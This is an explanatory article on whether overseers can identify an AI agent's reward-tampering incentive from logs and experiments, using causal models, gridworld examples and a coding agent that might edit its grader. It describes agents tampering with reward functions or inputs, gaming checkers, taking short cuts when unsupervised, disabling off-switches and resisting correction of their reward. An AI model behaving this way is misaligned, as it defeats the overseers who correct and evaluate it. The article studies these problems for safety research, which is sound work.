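# Can tampering incentives be identified from the data an agent's overseers can collect?

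## Reward tampering and the kinds of data overseers have

Reward tampering occurs when an AI agent raises its own reward by interfering with the process that produces it, instead of doing the task the reward is meant to encourage. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training in which an agent acts, receives a number (the reward) after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the sum of those numbers. Designers can convey the task to the agent only through this number, which has to come from a source such as a sensor, a test suite, a piece of scoring code or a person pressing a button. If the agent's actions can affect that source, tampering with it may be easier than doing the task.

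An agent has a *tampering incentive* when it can gain reward by influencing whatever produces the reward. Its overseers, the people who train, test and monitor it, would like to know whether it has such an incentive. This depends on what the agent's actions cause and what would have happened had it acted otherwise, but overseers mostly have records of what did happen. Researchers disagree about whether these records, or the experiments that overseers could add to them, can settle the question.

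### Two ways to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) supplies much of the vocabulary. It distinguishes the *observed reward*, which the agent receives, from the *intended reward*, which would track the task the designers want done. The *reward channel* connects the world to the observed reward through sensors, graders, reward code and human feedback. If $S_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, the observed reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings of the reward function as implemented at that step. The intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ stands for the settings the designers have in mind. The two settings can differ, and tampering becomes possible when the agent's actions help determine $\Theta_t$.

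Their running example is a gridworld, a board of squares on which the agent moves one step at a time and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The task is to push diamonds into a goal area. In the plain version, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

A modified board allows *reward-function tampering*, in which the agent changes the rule that turns states into reward. Two squares hold the weights for diamonds and rocks, and each weight flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its square. Visiting the user, who occupies another square, sets the weights to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The weights are initially wrong and favour rocks. The designers rely on the agent to visit the user and stay off the weight squares. An agent that maximises observed reward instead sets both weights to +1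 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds.

On another board, the agent leaves the reward function unchanged but alters the information that reaches it, which Everitt and colleagues call *RF-input tampering* (RF for reward function). Only four squares near the agent are visible, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. By visiting a special square, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view. It gets the most reward by covering the whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without having to move any real ones. A self-driving car would do the same if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, and stopped driving.

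Both definitions depend on what the designers intended, which is not part of the environment's dynamics. Reward-function tampering means breaking the conditions under which the designers expected the implemented reward to match the intended one. Input tampering means pushing the relation between the task and the observations outside its intended range. A robot that turns its head also changes what its camera shows, but that change is within the intended range. Everitt and colleagues point out that an ordinary description of states, actions and rewards does not determine whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. Someone must first label part of the environment as the reward function and state the conditions under which it should match the intended reward. Data cannot settle this choice, so overseers have to make it before they collect any.

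### When the reward is merely badly written

An agent can also collect unearned reward without altering the channel. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model has to replace six digits according to a rule table and give a twelve-digit answer, but the automatic checker compares only the last two digits. An answer that is wrong in the first ten digits and right in the last two earns as much as a correct one, so the model can exploit a flaw that was there from the start. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming a misspecified reward and distinguish it from tampering, although they count input tampering, in which false input makes the reward function give unearned reward, as a special kind of gaming. In both gaming and tampering, a measure stops tracking its goal once an agent acts on it, a failure known as *proxy breakdown*.

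The size of the gap between an agent's observed reward and a hidden reward that reflects the designers' intent is a poor guide to whether the agent tampered, so overseers have to know how the reward came about. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test environments from 2017, several of which have both kinds of reward. In Tomato Watering, where the agent can make dry tomatoes look watered, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 observed against 3.41 hidden, which is consistent with the agent exploiting the observation channel. The same model had a wider gap in Absent Supervisor, 28.09 against 13.39, without any tampering. There the models take a short cut through a hazardous region, and the observed reward penalises the short cut only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini stepped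 on and off a single arrow tile for points instead of circling the track, yet its hidden reward (12.66) was higher than its observed reward (9.43).

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The usual tool for such questions is the *structural causal model*. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having four parts: a set of unobserved background variables, a probability distribution over them, a set of observed variables, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from its causes and the background variables. A *unit* is one complete setting of the background variables. In medicine a unit is a patient, and for an AI system it is one episode, including everything about it that nobody recorded. An *intervention*, written do(x), replaces the function for a variable X with the constant x and leaves every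 other function unchanged. A *confounder* is an unobserved common cause of two variables.

In their example, a quarter of the patients at a clinic have a natural resistance to a disease, but nobody measures it. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure, and no other patients do. Physicians usually give a drug to patients with high blood pressure. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every non-resistant patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Three kinds of question about this clinic have quite different answers.

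- *Seeing* (observational quantities): among patients who took the drug 74% survived, against 32% of those who did not. The drug looks excellent.
- *Doing* (interventional quantities): if everyone had to take the drug 25% would survive, and if nobody took it 40% would. The drug is harmful on average. Resistance is the confounder that made it look good, since it leads both to a prescription and to survival.
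- *Imagining* (counterfactual quantities): of the patients who went untreated and died, how many would have lived had they taken the drug? About 2%.

Anyone who knows all the functions can compute the last figure, but no trial can sample it, because the patients are dead and nobody can go back and treat them.

### What data at one level leave open

Bareinboim and colleagues prove the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which makes this separation general. It states that data from a lower level almost never determine the answers at a higher one. A hospital's patient records do not by themselves determine the effect of prescribing the drug to everyone, no matter how many it holds. Even if the hospital also runs any number of trials, the results will not determine what would have happened to a particular patient.

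One of their constructions carries over to an AI agent. Let X record whether the agent opened the grader's file during an episode and Y whether the episode earned reward. In model A, one fair coin decides X and another decides Y, so opening the file has no effect on reward. In model B, a fair coin again decides X, but the second coin decides whether the episode earns reward only if the agent opens the file or only if it leaves the file alone. The logs look the same in both models, with each combination of X and Y in a quarter of episodes. Randomised experiments look the same too, since half the episodes earn reward whether overseers force the file open or keep it shut. But the models differ on what would have happened in an episode where the agent opened the file and earned reward. Without opening the file, it would still have earned the reward under model A but not under model B.

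A quantity is *identifiable* when the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2007) gives the standard way to show that a quantity is not identifiable, which is to find two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data but differ on the quantity. Models A and B are such a pair, even for an overseer with unlimited logs and experiments.

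A quantity is *partially identifiable* when the data confine it to a range without fixing its value. One example is the share of episodes in which opening the file makes the difference between no reward and reward. This share is zero in model A and one half in model B, and it cannot exceed one half, because only half of all episodes earn reward with the file open. Suppose that opening the file never deprives an agent of reward it would otherwise have had, which economists and statisticians call monotonicity. Then model B is ruled out and the share is exactly zero. But monotonicity has to be justified by something other than a trial. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) lists the corresponding quantity in a medical case as one that no trial can measure, so setting it to zero is an assumption. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*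 (2025) similarly distinguishes interventional constraints, which analysts can typically test, from the choice of a counterfactual model, which they often cannot.

Here, "almost never" means that if someone drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over models, the chance that its levels coincide would be zero. But engineers write a reward channel rather than drawing it at random, and they often know that some arrow is missing or that two components share no hidden cause. The theorem does not forbid using such *structural assumptions* to draw conclusions about a higher level from a lower one. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also gives exceptions to the theorem, the simplest being a fully deterministic model, in which interventions do settle the counterfactuals. Software with every random seed on record is closer to being deterministic than a patient is.

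### What overseers can collect

Overseers of an AI system have more to work with than a hospital has. Six sources of data matter for tampering.

- Logs of past episodes, which belong to the level of seeing. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, released traces of coding agents at work on hard software problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to recover the answer instead of deriving it. The attempts ran from mining the project's history for the official fix to sweeping the file system for hidden tests.
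- Randomised changes to the environment, which belong to the level of doing. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, a coin flip before each episode could decide whether a wall closes off the weight squares, and overseers would compare average reward with and without the wall.
- Changes to what one component perceives. Overseers could feed the reward function a randomly chosen picture of the goal area while the agent goes on seeing its own camera view. This is *counterfactual randomisation*, and it gives experimental access to some quantities at the level of imagining. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, who study agents with this option, require a statement of exactly which components an experimenter can reach, because a counterfactual can have a perfectly good mathematical definition and still be out of experimental reach.
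- Re-runs from a saved state. Overseers restore the board as it stood just before the agent stepped on a weight square, force a different move, and compare the outcomes. Shpitser and Pearl observe that nobody can both give a treatment to a person and withhold it from the same person. A saved state seems to offer just that, provided that it captures every factor that matters.
- Retraining under altered rules, a *mechanism intervention*. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use a mouse on three icy squares that ends up where it meant to go three times in four, with cheese on the right nine times in ten. Move the cheese mostly to the left, let the mouse learn about it, and the mouse changes direction. A change inside a single episode gives it no chance to adapt. Nor will a trained network with frozen weights adapt, which is why overseers have to rerun the training.
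- Readings of a model's internals. Overseers could try to decode from the agent's internal state where it represents the real diamonds as being while its camera shows fake ones. The decoding is the weak point: as Everitt and colleagues note, one model may store 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9).

Fuller logs and internal readings also change which factors count as unobserved. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026), this depends on the observer. Leaving out a factor can make even a simple log misleading. In the paper's model of a shop, an unrecorded operating error affects both the manager's orders and the profit. On days when the shelves are empty and the manager orders nothing, the average profit is 0.1. If software imposes the same decision when the shelves are empty, the average is 0.82.

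There are four main answers to the question of which of these data, under which assumptions, can establish whether an agent has a tampering incentive. The first is to read the incentive from the system's design, on the ground that an agent cannot gain by way of a variable if no causal path runs from its actions through that variable to its reward. The second is to experiment by changing how the agent's actions affect the world, letting it adapt, and seeing whether its policy follows the reward channel. The third, more modest answer is that the data usually yield a range of possible values, or a ranking of systems, and that overseers can act on those. The fourth and most sceptical is that behaviour alone cannot settle the question, because agents with different aims can act alike in every test that overseers run.

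## What a tampering incentive is in causal terms

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call an event an *instrumental goal* if the agent can cause it and it increases the agent's observed reward. In tampering, the event is a change to the reward channel. Overseers can often test each condition separately with an experiment. Showing that both hold together is harder, because the change the agent would have made to the channel and the reward that change would have brought must belong to the same episode.

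### Three definitions

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) makes the idea precise with a structural causal model in which one variable, the decision D, has no function until a *policy* supplies one. A policy is a rule that sets D based on what the agent observes beforehand (its decision context, written pa). The agent's utility $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of its rewards, and an optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

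A variable X has positive *value of control* if the agent could expect more utility by choosing how X comes about as well as choosing its own decision:

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] < \max_{\pi,\, g} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{g}]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy and g is a new function for X that uses the same inputs as the old one. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) called this an intervention incentive. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that this concept includes incentives that don't shape behaviour. A chess program would always benefit from being able to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so. Similarly, almost any agent would benefit from control over its grader, including an agent in a sandbox with no way to reach the grader.

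A *response incentive* concerns influence in the opposite direction, from X to the decision. A policy responds to X if, in some possible episode, setting X to another value would change what the agent does. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. In the Absent Supervisor gridworld, every policy that maximises observed reward takes the short cut only when no supervisor is present, so the supervisor's presence has a response incentive. Designers sometimes want such an incentive, since a system with a shutdown button ought to respond to the button.

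When X is part of the reward channel, the formal version of a tampering incentive is an *instrumental control incentive* on X. An agent has this incentive only if X is worth controlling and the agent's decision can control it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that picks posts to maximise clicks. It might get more clicks if its users had arrived with different opinions, so those original opinions have positive value of control. But the system has no instrumental control incentive on them, because no post can change the opinions with which a user arrived. It can have one on the opinions that users hold after reading the posts, because the posts affect those opinions and the opinions affect the clicks.

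### A quantity from two versions of one episode

The condition for an instrumental control incentive on X is that, for all optimal policies $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}]$$

The right-hand side is the utility that the agent expects from its own policy. The left-hand side contains a nested counterfactual, which an example from Carey and colleagues illustrates. A lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online, which affects test results both directly and by changing attendance. To isolate the effect through attendance, we can suppose that the lecture stays offline but that exactly those students attend who would have attended had it been online. The test results in this situation are the nested counterfactual.

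For an AI agent, computing $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ takes two passes through the same unit, with the same unobserved factors. The first pass sets the decision to d and records the resulting value of X, which is $X_d$. The second pass lets the agent follow its policy but forces X to that value, and everything downstream responds as usual. The resulting utility is $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$. Averaging it over units gives the left-hand side.

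*Agent Incentives* does not specify which d to use. Carey and colleagues require that, for every optimal policy, the two sides differ for some alternative decision d in some context that occurs with positive probability. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also includes "there exists d" in its definition. The choice of d may therefore vary between optimal policies, which matters when several policies are optimal.

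Side effects do not count as incentives under this definition. Suppose every optimal policy for a coding task fills the grader's disk with temporary files, but no reward depends on disk space. Forcing the disk to the state it would have had under another decision does not change utility, so there is no incentive on disk space, even though every optimal policy uses it up. A variable can also be a good predictor of success without being a means to it. In an example from the 2019 paper, exercise makes a person fitter and also dirties their gym clothes. Dirty clothes are evidence of fitness, but dirtying them in some other way would not make anyone fitter.

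The condition is looser than the everyday notion of a motive to tamper in two ways. First, it uses ≠, so a loss of utility satisfies it as well as a gain. If an attempted edit could only crash the grader and lose the reward, an honest agent would still have an instrumental control incentive on the grader, because the grader's state under the other decision would lower its utility. But the agent would not be tempted to make the edit. Overseers want to know whether tampering would benefit the agent, so they also need the direction of the difference. Second, the condition does not require the effect through X to be the agent's reason for acting. *The Reasons that Agents Act* describes a stricter notion, under which an agent that intends to influence X would be willing to switch to an alternative policy if the same effect on X were guaranteed anyway.

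### The link to mediation

Medical statisticians had been studying the same quantity for decades when Everitt and colleagues noticed the correspondence. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considers a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which may in turn act on the disease. How much of the drug's effect runs through the aspirin? His answer is to withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin that he or she would have taken under treatment. The average change in outcome is the *natural indirect effect*. With x* as the reference treatment, x as the alternative and Z as the intermediate variable, it is

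$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}]$$

An instrumental control incentive on X exists when, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision would change utility through its effect on X.

Pearl explains that ordinary trials do not measure this effect because they cannot show how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated. Randomising the drug, or both the drug and the aspirin, does not solve this problem without further assumptions. There is a separate dispute about whether software lets overseers run the same episode both with and without the treatment.

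### The grader example

Suppose a coding agent can either do honest work (D = 0) or try to edit the grader (D = 1), but not both in one episode. Let X = 1 if the grader is altered and X = 0 if it is intact. The agent's only reward is Y, which is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The agent sees nothing beforehand that would help it choose.

- Honest work never alters the grader, and it passes half the time.
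- An attempt alters the grader half the time.
- An altered grader passes everything.
- An attempt that fails to alter the grader never passes.

Each episode has a hidden factor that determines whether an edit would succeed and whether honest work would pass. In *model A*, edits succeed exactly when honest work would have passed, and in *model B*, exactly when it would have failed. (These models are unrelated to the coin-flip pair in the previous section.) Either could describe a real system. Small projects might be easy both to repair and to break into, as in model A. Or the most elaborate test suites might be the hardest to satisfy and have the most places to tamper with, as in model B.

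Experiments by the overseers give the same results in model A and model B. If the overseers randomise D alone, honest work and tampering attempts each pass in 50% of episodes, and an attempt passes exactly when the grader is altered. If they set both D and X, every episode passes when they alter the grader. When they keep it intact, honest work passes 50% of the time and attempts never pass. If they set X and leave D to the agent, they get a mixture of these results. Logs do not distinguish the models either, because the agent chooses without seeing the hidden factor.

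The nested quantity is the rate at which honest work would pass if the grader were in the state that a tampering attempt would have produced in the same episode. It depends on how the two hidden facts combine.

| Model | Share of episodes | Honest work, left alone | Grader after an attempt | Honest work with that grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | half | passes | altered | passes |
| A | half | fails | intact | fails |
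| B | half | passes | intact | passes |
| B | half | fails | altered | passes |

In model A the pass rate is 50%, the same as for honest work alone, because an attempt would have altered the grader only in episodes that honest work passes anyway. In model B the pass rate is 100%, because an altered grader would pass every episode that honest work fails.

Whether these figures imply an incentive depends on the optimal policies. Both actions pass half the time, so every policy is optimal, including one that tosses a coin. The incentive is absent if even one optimal policy has the same pass rate whichever alternative decision d supplies the grader's state. In model A, always working honestly is such a policy, since it passes 50% of the time under either choice of d. Model B has no such policy. Any policy that sometimes works honestly would pass more often with the grader state that an attempt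 produces, and always attempting would fall from 50% to 0% with the intact grader that honest work leaves behind. The incentive is therefore absent in A and present in B. The result for B depends on the free choice of d. If d had to be the attempt for every policy, always attempting would show no difference, and the incentive would be absent from B too.

The pass rates don't measure this quantity, but it affects how much the agent can gain from tampering. Suppose a later version of the agent learns to predict which edits will succeed. In model B it can tamper in the half of episodes where tampering works, do honest work in the other half, and pass every time. In model A the same knowledge doesn't help, because the edit fails whenever honest work fails, so the agent can't pass more than half the time.

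### Why the experiments cannot tell the models apart

Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021), in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, prove that any nested counterfactual can be rewritten as a sum of probabilities without nesting. Here, with the first subscript of Y for the decision and the second for the grader, the sum is

$$P(Y_{0,X_1}=1) = P(Y_{0,0}=1,\ X_1=0) + P(Y_{0,1}=1,\ X_1=1)$$

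The first term is the share of episodes in which honest work would pass and an edit would fail, which is zero in A and 50% in B. The second term is the share in which an edit would succeed, since an altered grader passes everything, and it is 50% in both models. Experiments show that honest work passes half the time and that edits fail half the time, but not how often both would be true of the same episode, because observing each requires a different decision and an episode has only one. Correa and colleagues show that when a hidden common cause links X and Y, as it does here, no set of experiments on the variables in the diagram identifies such a term.

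If there is no hidden common cause, the two facts are independent and the first term is half of a half. Pearl's formula gives the same result by weighting the pass rate of honest work in each grader state by how often an attempt produces that state:

$$0.5 \times 50\% + 0.5 \times 100\% = 75\%$$

Overseers cannot get the 100% in this sum from logs, which never contain honest work alongside an altered grader, so they have to alter the grader themselves. If independence holds, honest work would gain 25 percentage points from the grader state that an attempt produces, and the incentive is present. *Agent Incentives* assumes this independence in its definitions by giving each variable its own separate source of randomness. Anyone who suspects a hidden common cause has to add it to the diagram as an unobserved variable. If overseers could record that variable, they could apply Pearl's formula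 separately for each of its values and get the correct 50% for A and 100% for B.

Statisticians call this independence *cross-world* because it relates the result under one action to the state of the intermediate variable under another. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (Chen and Lin, 2025) distinguishes it from the ordinary assumption that, under a single action, nothing unrecorded connects the intermediate variable to the outcome. Researchers can in principle test the ordinary assumption by observing the intermediate variable's natural value and then overriding it. An overseer who ran this test on the coding agent would find nothing wrong in either model, because the hidden factor links only what happens under different actions. When the agent works honestly, the grader's state never varies. When it attempts to tamper,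 the result depends only on the state in which the overseer puts the grader, whatever its natural state was.

Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe an applied setting in which the assumption also fails, even though the treatment affects no confounder of the intermediate variable and the outcome. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) states that randomisation cannot enforce the assumption and that no data can falsify it, and *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) reports that the assumption's main critics object to it for this reason. Without the assumption, the experiments on the coding agent show only that the figure is between 50% and 100%. The third view is about what overseers can do with such ranges.

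One alternative is to measure the *interventional* indirect effect, which replaces the grader state that an attempt would have produced in a given episode with one drawn at random from those that attempts produce. Trials can estimate this effect, which is a gain of 25 points in both models. That is misleading for model A, where honest work would not have gained from the attempt's grader state in any episode. Chen and Lin also examine a *separable* effect, which requires splitting the decision into a part that acts only on the intermediate variable and a part that acts only on the outcome. For the coding agent, this would mean an episode that combines honest work with an attempted edit. They conclude that the natural effect is the most fundamental of the three, and that researchers who want a testable assumption have to give up some of the natural effect's meaning. That seems right for a tampering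 incentive, because an average over randomly drawn grader states does not show whether the agent would gain in the episodes it actually faces.

### When experiments are enough

Overseers can identify what a *tampering* agent gains from an altered grader, even though the data don't settle what an *honest* agent would gain from one. If the agent still attempts to tamper but the grader is set to the state that honest work would have left, which is always intact, the pass rate drops from 50% to 0% in both models. Overseers can produce this combination in an experiment, so they need no cross-world assumption.

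This second comparison is the natural indirect effect as defined in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), which holds the treatment at its active value, whereas Pearl holds it at the reference value. The textbook prefers this version because it and a matching direct effect add up to the total effect. The coding agent loses 50 points by giving up honest work and gains 50 by altering the grader, so the total effect of an attempt is zero. An overseer who compared only the average reward of the two actions would see no effect of tampering.

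A small change in the pay-offs can therefore make the diagnosis independent of the hidden factor. Suppose that attempts altered the grader in 60% of episodes and passed only in those. Always attempting would then be the only optimal policy, and forcing the grader to stay intact would reduce its pass rate from 60% to 0%, so the incentive would be present whatever the hidden factor did. The cross-world quantity determines whether the incentive is present only when honest work does at least as well as tampering. Overseers try to design their systems to meet that condition, so they are aiming for the case in which the diagnosis depends on the cross-world quantity.

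### Four diagnoses

Overseers may want to know about one particular pass, where the log shows an attempt and an altered grader. In both models, the agent would not have passed if the edit had failed. If the agent had worked honestly instead, it would have passed in model A and failed in model B. This second comparison has the same form as a question Correa and colleagues use to illustrate counterfactuals, which asks whether Joe, who received the treatment and died, would be alive without it. An investigator who blames tampering for an undeserved pass is making the second comparison, and overseers can't determine its answer from the log or from any trial on D and X.

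An incentive alone does not determine whether an agent would tamper in a new setting, because that depends on the agent's policy. Carey and colleagues stress that incentives are relative to an environment. An incentive analysis also assumes that the agent is capable enough to do what helps it reach its goals, but a trained system may miss an opportunity or keep a habit from training. To see how the policy depends on the reward channel, overseers can change how the channel works and let the agent adapt. They have to assume that its behaviour carries over to settings they never try.

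In the table, *doing* and *imagining* are the interventional and counterfactual levels of the hierarchy.

| Diagnosis | What overseers have to compare | Level needed | In models A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent affect the channel? | The grader's state after an attempt and after honest work | Doing | Altered half the time against never, in both |
| Does it gain through the channel? | Its reward with the grader as it is, and with the grader as another decision would have left it | Imagining in general; doing is enough if there is no hidden common cause, or if the other decision always leaves the grader in the same state | Honest agent: no gain in A, 50 points in B. Tampering agent: 50 points in both |
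| Did tampering cause this pass? | The pass that occurred, and the result of honest work in the same episode | Imagining, for a single unit | Honest work would have passed in A and failed in B |
| Would it tamper in a new setting? | The agent's choices before and after a lasting change to the channel | Doing, by mechanism intervention; an untried setting also needs an assumption that behaviour carries over | Open in both, since neither model fixes the agent's policy |

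## First view: the incentive can be read from the system's design

No experiment on the coding agent could determine what an honest agent would gain from an altered grader. Researchers who reason from a system's design avoid having to measure that gain by looking for causal links that the design leaves out. If the agent's actions cannot affect the grader, or the grader cannot affect the agent's reward, the gain is zero in every episode.

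Proponents of this view use the *causal influence diagram*, a graph of nodes and arrows in which no chain of arrows loops back on itself. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards (the utility nodes), and circles for the other relevant variables. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one variable may affect another. An arrow into a square means that the agent knows the variable when it decides. The diagram shows possible influences without assigning numbers to them.

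### The path criterion

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. A diagram admits the incentive if at least one model with those arrows has it.

The "only if" half, known as soundness, follows from the two passes that define the nested counterfactual. The first pass forces the decision to d and records X. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X takes the value it would have had anyway, and forcing it to that value in the second pass changes nothing. If no path leads from X to utility, X may change, but utility doesn't depend on it. Either way, utility stays the same in every episode, not just on average. The argument therefore requires no cross-world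 assumption, and a hidden factor like the one that separates models A and B of the coding agent would not affect it.

Carey (2024) shows the "if" half, completeness, in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* by constructing a model for any diagram that has such a path. The decision is 0 or 1, every variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else stays at 0. The best decision is 1, which earns 1. If X is forced to the value it would have had under decision 0, the agent earns 0, so the incentive is present. Completeness means that no rule based on the arrows alone could exclude more incentives. It doesn't mean that a system with the path probably has the incentive. Carey also shows how to rule out incentives in a system with many decisions by treating all but one of them as ordinary variables.

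Everitt, Carey and colleagues argue in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that the arrows in a causal influence diagram are often enough to infer important aspects of an agent's incentives, with few assumptions about how the agent works inside, and that less information is often not enough. Carey and colleagues cite an argument by Miller and co-authors (2019) that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions. If that is right, an overseer who distrusts the arrows still needs some causal assumptions to infer incentives from the logs.

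The approach has also produced correct predictions. Everitt and colleagues drew diagrams for several training algorithms in a setting where a user may interrupt the agent. Black-box methods such as evolutionary strategies take every causal path into account, including the one through the off-switch. Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to, uses an update rule that assumes the agent's next action will be optimal and ignores interruptions. The diagrams implied that black-box optimisers would try to disable the switch and that Q-learners would not, and gridworld experiments confirmed both predictions.

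### Taking the reward function off the path

The rocks-and-diamonds board with its weight squares is a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, except that its reward function can change. The agent's first action can affect the weights at the next step ($\Theta_2$), and the weights affect the reward at that step. Because this directed path runs through the reward function, an ordinary reward-maximising agent may have an incentive to tamper. If the reward function already gave the maximum in every state, the agent would have no such incentive because it could gain nothing by tampering, even though the path would still exist.

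Designers would like to cut this path and keep the one that runs from the action through the positions of the diamonds. *Current-RF optimisation*, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber (2007), does this by changing what the agent maximises. At step k the agent simulates possible futures and scores them all with the reward function in force at step k:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

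Rewriting a later reward function no longer raises the score. The agent also cannot rewrite the current one, because $\Theta_k$ is fixed before the agent acts.

However, $\Theta_2$ still affects the score through a longer path. At the next step the agent will pursue whatever reward function it then has, so changing $\Theta_2$ changes its next action, and through that the state and the score under its current reward function. An agent that plans for this has a reason to keep its reward function as it is. On the board, where the initial weights favour rocks, the agent gathers rocks and avoids both the weight squares and the user, who would correct the weights. An incentive to resist correction has replaced the incentive to inflate the reward.

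Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that removes this path too. The agent plans as if it will choose all its future actions using the current reward function, even though it won't, so its objective has no path through $\Theta_2$. On the board, it gathers diamonds as intended, without avoiding the user or touching the weights.

These results also assume that other arrows are missing. The first assumption is that the reward function has no direct effect on the world, which would be false if the agent could win other parties' trust by showing them a more cooperative reward function. The second is that the score for a state depends on that state and not on the reward function in force at the time. The result for the agent that plans around its own future changes also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world will respond. Otherwise, the agent might tamper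 just to learn from the user's reaction.

Another remedy is for the agent to treat the user's feedback as evidence about the intended reward, which the agent's actions cannot alter. But someone has to specify how feedback relates to intentions, and Everitt and colleagues point out that, within the model, the agent cannot learn this relation from data because it never observes the intended reward. The agent also still has an incentive to make the feedback more informative, which is usually welcome but could lead the agent to interrogate the user by force.

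### Fake diamonds and beliefs

When the agent tapes fake diamonds to its camera, the path from its action to its reward runs through the camera's relation to the world and then the picture. One remedy is a reward function that takes the whole history of actions and observations as input and gives reward only while the agent follows a course known to do the task. On the board with the fake diamonds, that course is to move one step up, move one step right, and stop. Everitt and colleagues concede that this remedy is of little practical use, since it would typically be easier to program the course directly.

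Their other remedy, which Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to reward the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what its camera shows. An agent that has just stuck a fake diamond on its lens can know that the diamond is fake. To stop the agent from tampering with its beliefs instead, designers reuse the earlier method and have it plan as if its current predictive model will stay in use, so no path runs through later versions of that model.

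The arrows give less assurance here, because observations still feed the agent's beliefs, so its actions can still affect the reward through the camera. The remedy succeeds only if the reward function reads the beliefs correctly and the beliefs track the real diamonds. Training on this board gives some pressure towards tracking them, because the camera starts out clean and the agent can clear it again, so the real positions help to predict later pictures. In an environment where no later observation depended on the real diamonds, training a model only to predict observations would give no pressure to represent them.

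### Rewarding only some of an action's effects

Designers can apply the same idea to the click-maximising recommender, which has an incentive to change its users' opinions. The redesigned system maximises the clicks it predicts from each user's original opinions, so no causal path to its objective runs through the changed opinions. A reader's comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a critique of this redesign, gives an example. A user follows a link to a cat post half the time and to a first panda post 40% of the time, but anyone who reads one panda post will click on every later one. The sequence ends after five posts or at the first link the user doesn't follow. Panda posts bring an average of 2 clicks and cat posts just under 1, so an ordinary click-maximiser shows pandas. Predicted from the user's original opinions, panda posts would bring only about 0.66 clicks, so the redesigned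 system shows cats.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent maximises the utility of its action a with the delicate part Z held at the value it would have taken under some default action $\bar{a}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{U}_{a,\,Z_{\bar{a}}}\right]$$

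Current-RF optimisation is a special case in which Z is the reward function and stays frozen at its present value.

This is another nested counterfactual, but now the agent has to train on it. This is not a problem for the coding agent. If the default is honest work, the grader is always intact under that default, so overseers only have to restore a clean copy of the grader before it scores the work, and the agent gains nothing by tampering.

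This becomes harder over several steps. Suppose the agent's first action changes the project's files, and the files affect both the final score and what later actions can do to the grader. To compute the objective, designers then need the files as the agent left them, to score the work, and as the default action would have left them, to work out the grader's state. No experiment can produce both in one episode. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that experiments do not identify these effects beyond a single step, and the result they rely on already assumes no hidden common causes. Designers need either further assumptions, which are easier to justify in a simulator, or an estimate of how the delicate part would have evolved by itself.

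A poor estimate still removes the incentive, so long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this in a small environment where a person blocks the short way to an ice cream. The long way earns 1 and the short way 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10, while an agent that plans as if the person will stay put takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the second agent takes the short way.

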